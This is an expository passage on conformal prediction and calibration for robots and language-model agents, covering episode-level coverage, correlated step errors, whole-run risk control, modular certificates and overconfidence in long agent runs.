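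In the calibration episodes, each situation follows only correct actions. In use, the robot's actions are also correct until a prediction set misses the correct option, because before then either the set contains only that option or a person picks it out. The threshold therefore changes how often the robot asks a person, but not which situations it meets before the first miss. An episode counts as a failure once a set misses, so it doesn't matter that later situations may differ from those in calibration.

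This argument holds only if the person always chooses correctly. It also treats a correct plan as a completed task, so it does not cover failures in execution, such as the robot dropping the bowl. In its basic form, it assumes that each step has only one correct action. Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios and chose a stricter level so that they could be 99% confident that coverage with that particular calibration set would meet the target. For a 90% target, this means running the ordinary rule at a little over 93%. They reported that their method needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

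An episode can also be reduced to its most important moment. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had a person watch a robot and stop each run when it first became unsafe. The state at that moment is the run's only calibration point. The warning system raises an alert whenever the robot comes within a distance r of any recorded state. The value of r is the k-th smallest of the distances from each recorded state to its nearest neighbour among the others.

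A new unsafe run ends in a state drawn from the same distribution, so the system fails to flag that final state with probability at most α. A run with no alert has none at its final state either, so the probability that an unsafe run goes without any alert is also at most α. In one simulation, 52% of a quadcopter's demonstration runs ended in a crash. With 25 unsafe runs and α = 20%, the bound on crashes without a warning is 0.2 × 52%, or about 10% of runs. There were no collisions in 50 test flights. But an alert in the unsafe state itself counts as a success, even if it comes too late to act on. Feldman and colleagues suggest labelling a state a few steps before the failure instead. The guarantee also does not limit false alarms.

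### Why step confidence does not multiply

Language-model agents search for documents, call software tools and act on the results, often over many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (August 2026), shows that multiplying the model's confidence in each step can give a wrong estimate of the chance that a run succeeds, even if every step's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

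Their counterexample has two steps whose success depends on the same toss of a fair coin. Each succeeds half the time, so a stated confidence of 50% is calibrated at both steps, and the product is 25%. If both steps succeed on heads, the run succeeds 50% of the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it never succeeds. In general, with step success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

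P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

This assumes that a run succeeds only if every step does, which is not true of an agent that can retry a failed step.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent had at most 50 steps to complete a task. A step counted as correct if it did not move the agent further from the goal, according to a built-in expert planner. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the steps' average success rates predicted a 49.0% chance of 20 correct steps in a row, but the actual rate was 62.2%. For 50 steps, the predicted rate was 13.9% and the actual rate was 27.4%. The actual rates were higher because errors tended to fall in the same runs, leaving more runs without any.

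Overconfidence can matter much more than dependence. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four unrelated questions. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, it got all four right in 42% of chains. Multiplying its actual accuracies gave an estimate of 37%, while multiplying its stated confidences gave 84%.

### Calibrating on complete runs

The survey lists conformal guarantees for agents as an open problem. An agent's steps depend on its history, its earlier decisions change the distribution of later states, and whether a step was right may depend on how the task ends. Running split conformal prediction separately at each step therefore gives no guarantee for the whole run. Lin and colleagues call for guarantees under explicit assumptions about how the steps depend on each other.

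None of these obstacles prevents calibration on complete runs. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, treat each run as one exchangeable case and choose which runs to accept. The others go to a person, or the agent retrieves its evidence again. Each step gets a risk score Sⱼ between 0 and 1, such as a measure of how poorly a document supports the answer, and the run's score is 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T). The system accepts runs that score at most λ, where λ is the largest value satisfying

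(1 + number of accepted calibration runs that failed)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration runs and α = 10%, the rule can accept at most nine failures. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) derives the same kind of guarantee for language models solving problems, by counting ranks. It assigns every successful run an infinite score. A new run can then be both accepted and wrong only if its score is among the ten smallest of the 100 scores, including its own, which has probability at most 10%. The argument makes no assumption about dependence between the words or steps within a run.

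A run's score is the product of its step scores, as if the steps were independent. The guarantee doesn't depend on that assumption, because the product only ranks the runs and calibration sets the threshold from their actual failures. A bad score only makes the system reject more good runs.

The choice of failure label is more important. Suppose 3% of runs are accepted with a wrong answer, and another 9% with an answer that looks right but rests on an irrelevant document. Calibration that counts only wrong answers as failures would meet a 10% limit, even though 12% of runs are accepted with some failure. For validity, it is enough that the calibration labels take the retrieval and tool steps into account. Opoku and Banahene conclude that the score itself must do so, but a better score only increases the number of runs the system can accept.

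The limit applies to all runs, including rejected ones, so the failure rate among accepted runs can exceed it. When tools or documents change, Opoku and Banahene also weight past runs by their similarity to current ones and report the effective number of runs, (Σw)²/Σw². If one run out of 100 has half the total weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, the effective number is about four.

### Certifying modules calibrated separately

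Whole-run scores are not always available. Different suppliers may have calibrated the modules of a system separately and may disclose only whether each set missed. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, asks what an audit can still establish about such a system. For two modules with miss rates p₁ and p₂,

P(at least one miss) = p₁ + p₂ − P(both miss).

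The union bound ignores the last term, so evidence that the modules often miss together can tighten it. If the auditor sees both modules' results on the same cases, the simplest approach is to count the cases where at least one module misses and compute an upper confidence limit for that rate. A modular certificate instead adds separate upper limits for p₁ and p₂ and subtracts a lower limit for the probability that both miss.

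Li tested a system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the attack variant, using six open language models on two datasets. Each module had a 5% target miss rate, so the union bound on the chance that either module misses was 10%. Both prediction sets contained the correct label in 92.7% of cases on average. With 3,500 audit cases on one dataset and 1,376 on the other, the direct audit gave an average upper limit of 8.6% on that chance, a relative reduction of 13.7% from the union bound. The modular certificate gave a relative reduction of only 0.6%. With smaller audits of 397 and 109 cases, the direct limit was 12.4%, which is higher than the union bound available without an audit.

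The actual miss rate averaged 7.3%, compared with the union bound of 10%. Dependence explains less than half of this gap. The modules' own miss rates added up to only about 8.4%, and overlapping misses lowered the actual rate by another 1.1 points. The correlation between misses was close to zero on one dataset and averaged 0.58 on the other. An earlier version of the experiment found an average correlation of 0.78 across its tests, but its second module only renamed the first one's categories, so the two were bound to miss together.

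Small overlaps take many cases to detect. If both modules miss on the same 0.1% of cases, an auditor needs to check about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such miss.

With three or more modules, subtracting the overlap of every pair can understate how often at least one module misses. Suppose three modules each miss 5% of the time, and every pair misses together 3% of the time. Subtracting all three overlaps gives 15% − 9% = 6%, but the true rate must be between 7% and 9%, depending on how often all three miss at once. Li proves that it is safe to subtract only overlaps that link the modules without forming a loop. Here that means any two of the three overlaps, which gives 15% − 6% = 9%. The experiments did not test this case.

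The certificate requires a fixed system and an independent audit sample of the kind of cases it will face. It then applies to that system at a chosen confidence level, whereas the 10% union bound holds on average over calibration sets. The original coverage guarantees also need calibration data similar to the data in use. When Li calibrated the first module on one dataset and ran it on the other, its prediction sets missed the true label in every case across all 12 tests, even with a model whose top answer was right 78% of the time. Almost all the sets were empty, which an operator could have noticed without knowing the true labels.

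Li recommends the modular certificate only when joint calibration is impossible. If every module's scores are available on the same cases, PASC calibrates the largest score across modules, which is similar to the episode score above.

### Episodes already under way

An episode-level guarantee averages over easy and hard tasks, and over everything that might happen during a run. Suppose 80% of tasks are short and free of misses 97.5% of the time, while the other 20% are long and free of misses only 60% of the time. Coverage per episode is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%. This figure is right when we don't yet know which kind of task has started. Any run still going after all the short tasks would have finished is a long one, so its coverage is 60%.

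Agents show the same pattern. Lin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B on 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents, allowing up to six steps per question. The model succeeded on 65.7% of questions overall, but on 77.1% of the runs that took exactly three steps and 13.3% of those that reached the sixth.

At every step, each model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. These estimates did not fall enough as runs went on. The table shows how far the average estimate was above or below the actual success rate, in percentage points. "Early" means steps 1–2 on HotpotQA and the first ten of 50 steps in ALFWorld. "Late" means steps 4–6 on HotpotQA and the last ten steps in ALFWorld.

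| Model | Task | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | +30.1 | +83.2 |

The late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 estimates, and only the two small open models had runs of up to 50 steps. In ALFWorld, the number of steps taken so far predicted success better than either model's own estimate.

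One partial remedy is to treat the runs that reach step 40 as a separate group and calibrate the remaining steps on past runs that also got that far. If only five of 100 calibration runs did, that is too few, because a 90% target requires at least nine. Even with enough data, the guarantee would average over all runs that reach step 40, including those that are going well and those that are beyond recovery. As with time series, no useful method can guarantee coverage conditional on everything that has happened so far without further assumptions.

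Waiting for clearer evidence also has a drawback. In the Qwen3.5-9B runs in ALFWorld that contained an error, the first error came about 35% of the way through on average, and the model's stated confidence in that action averaged 86%. In 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but only 10% of them completed the task within 50 steps.
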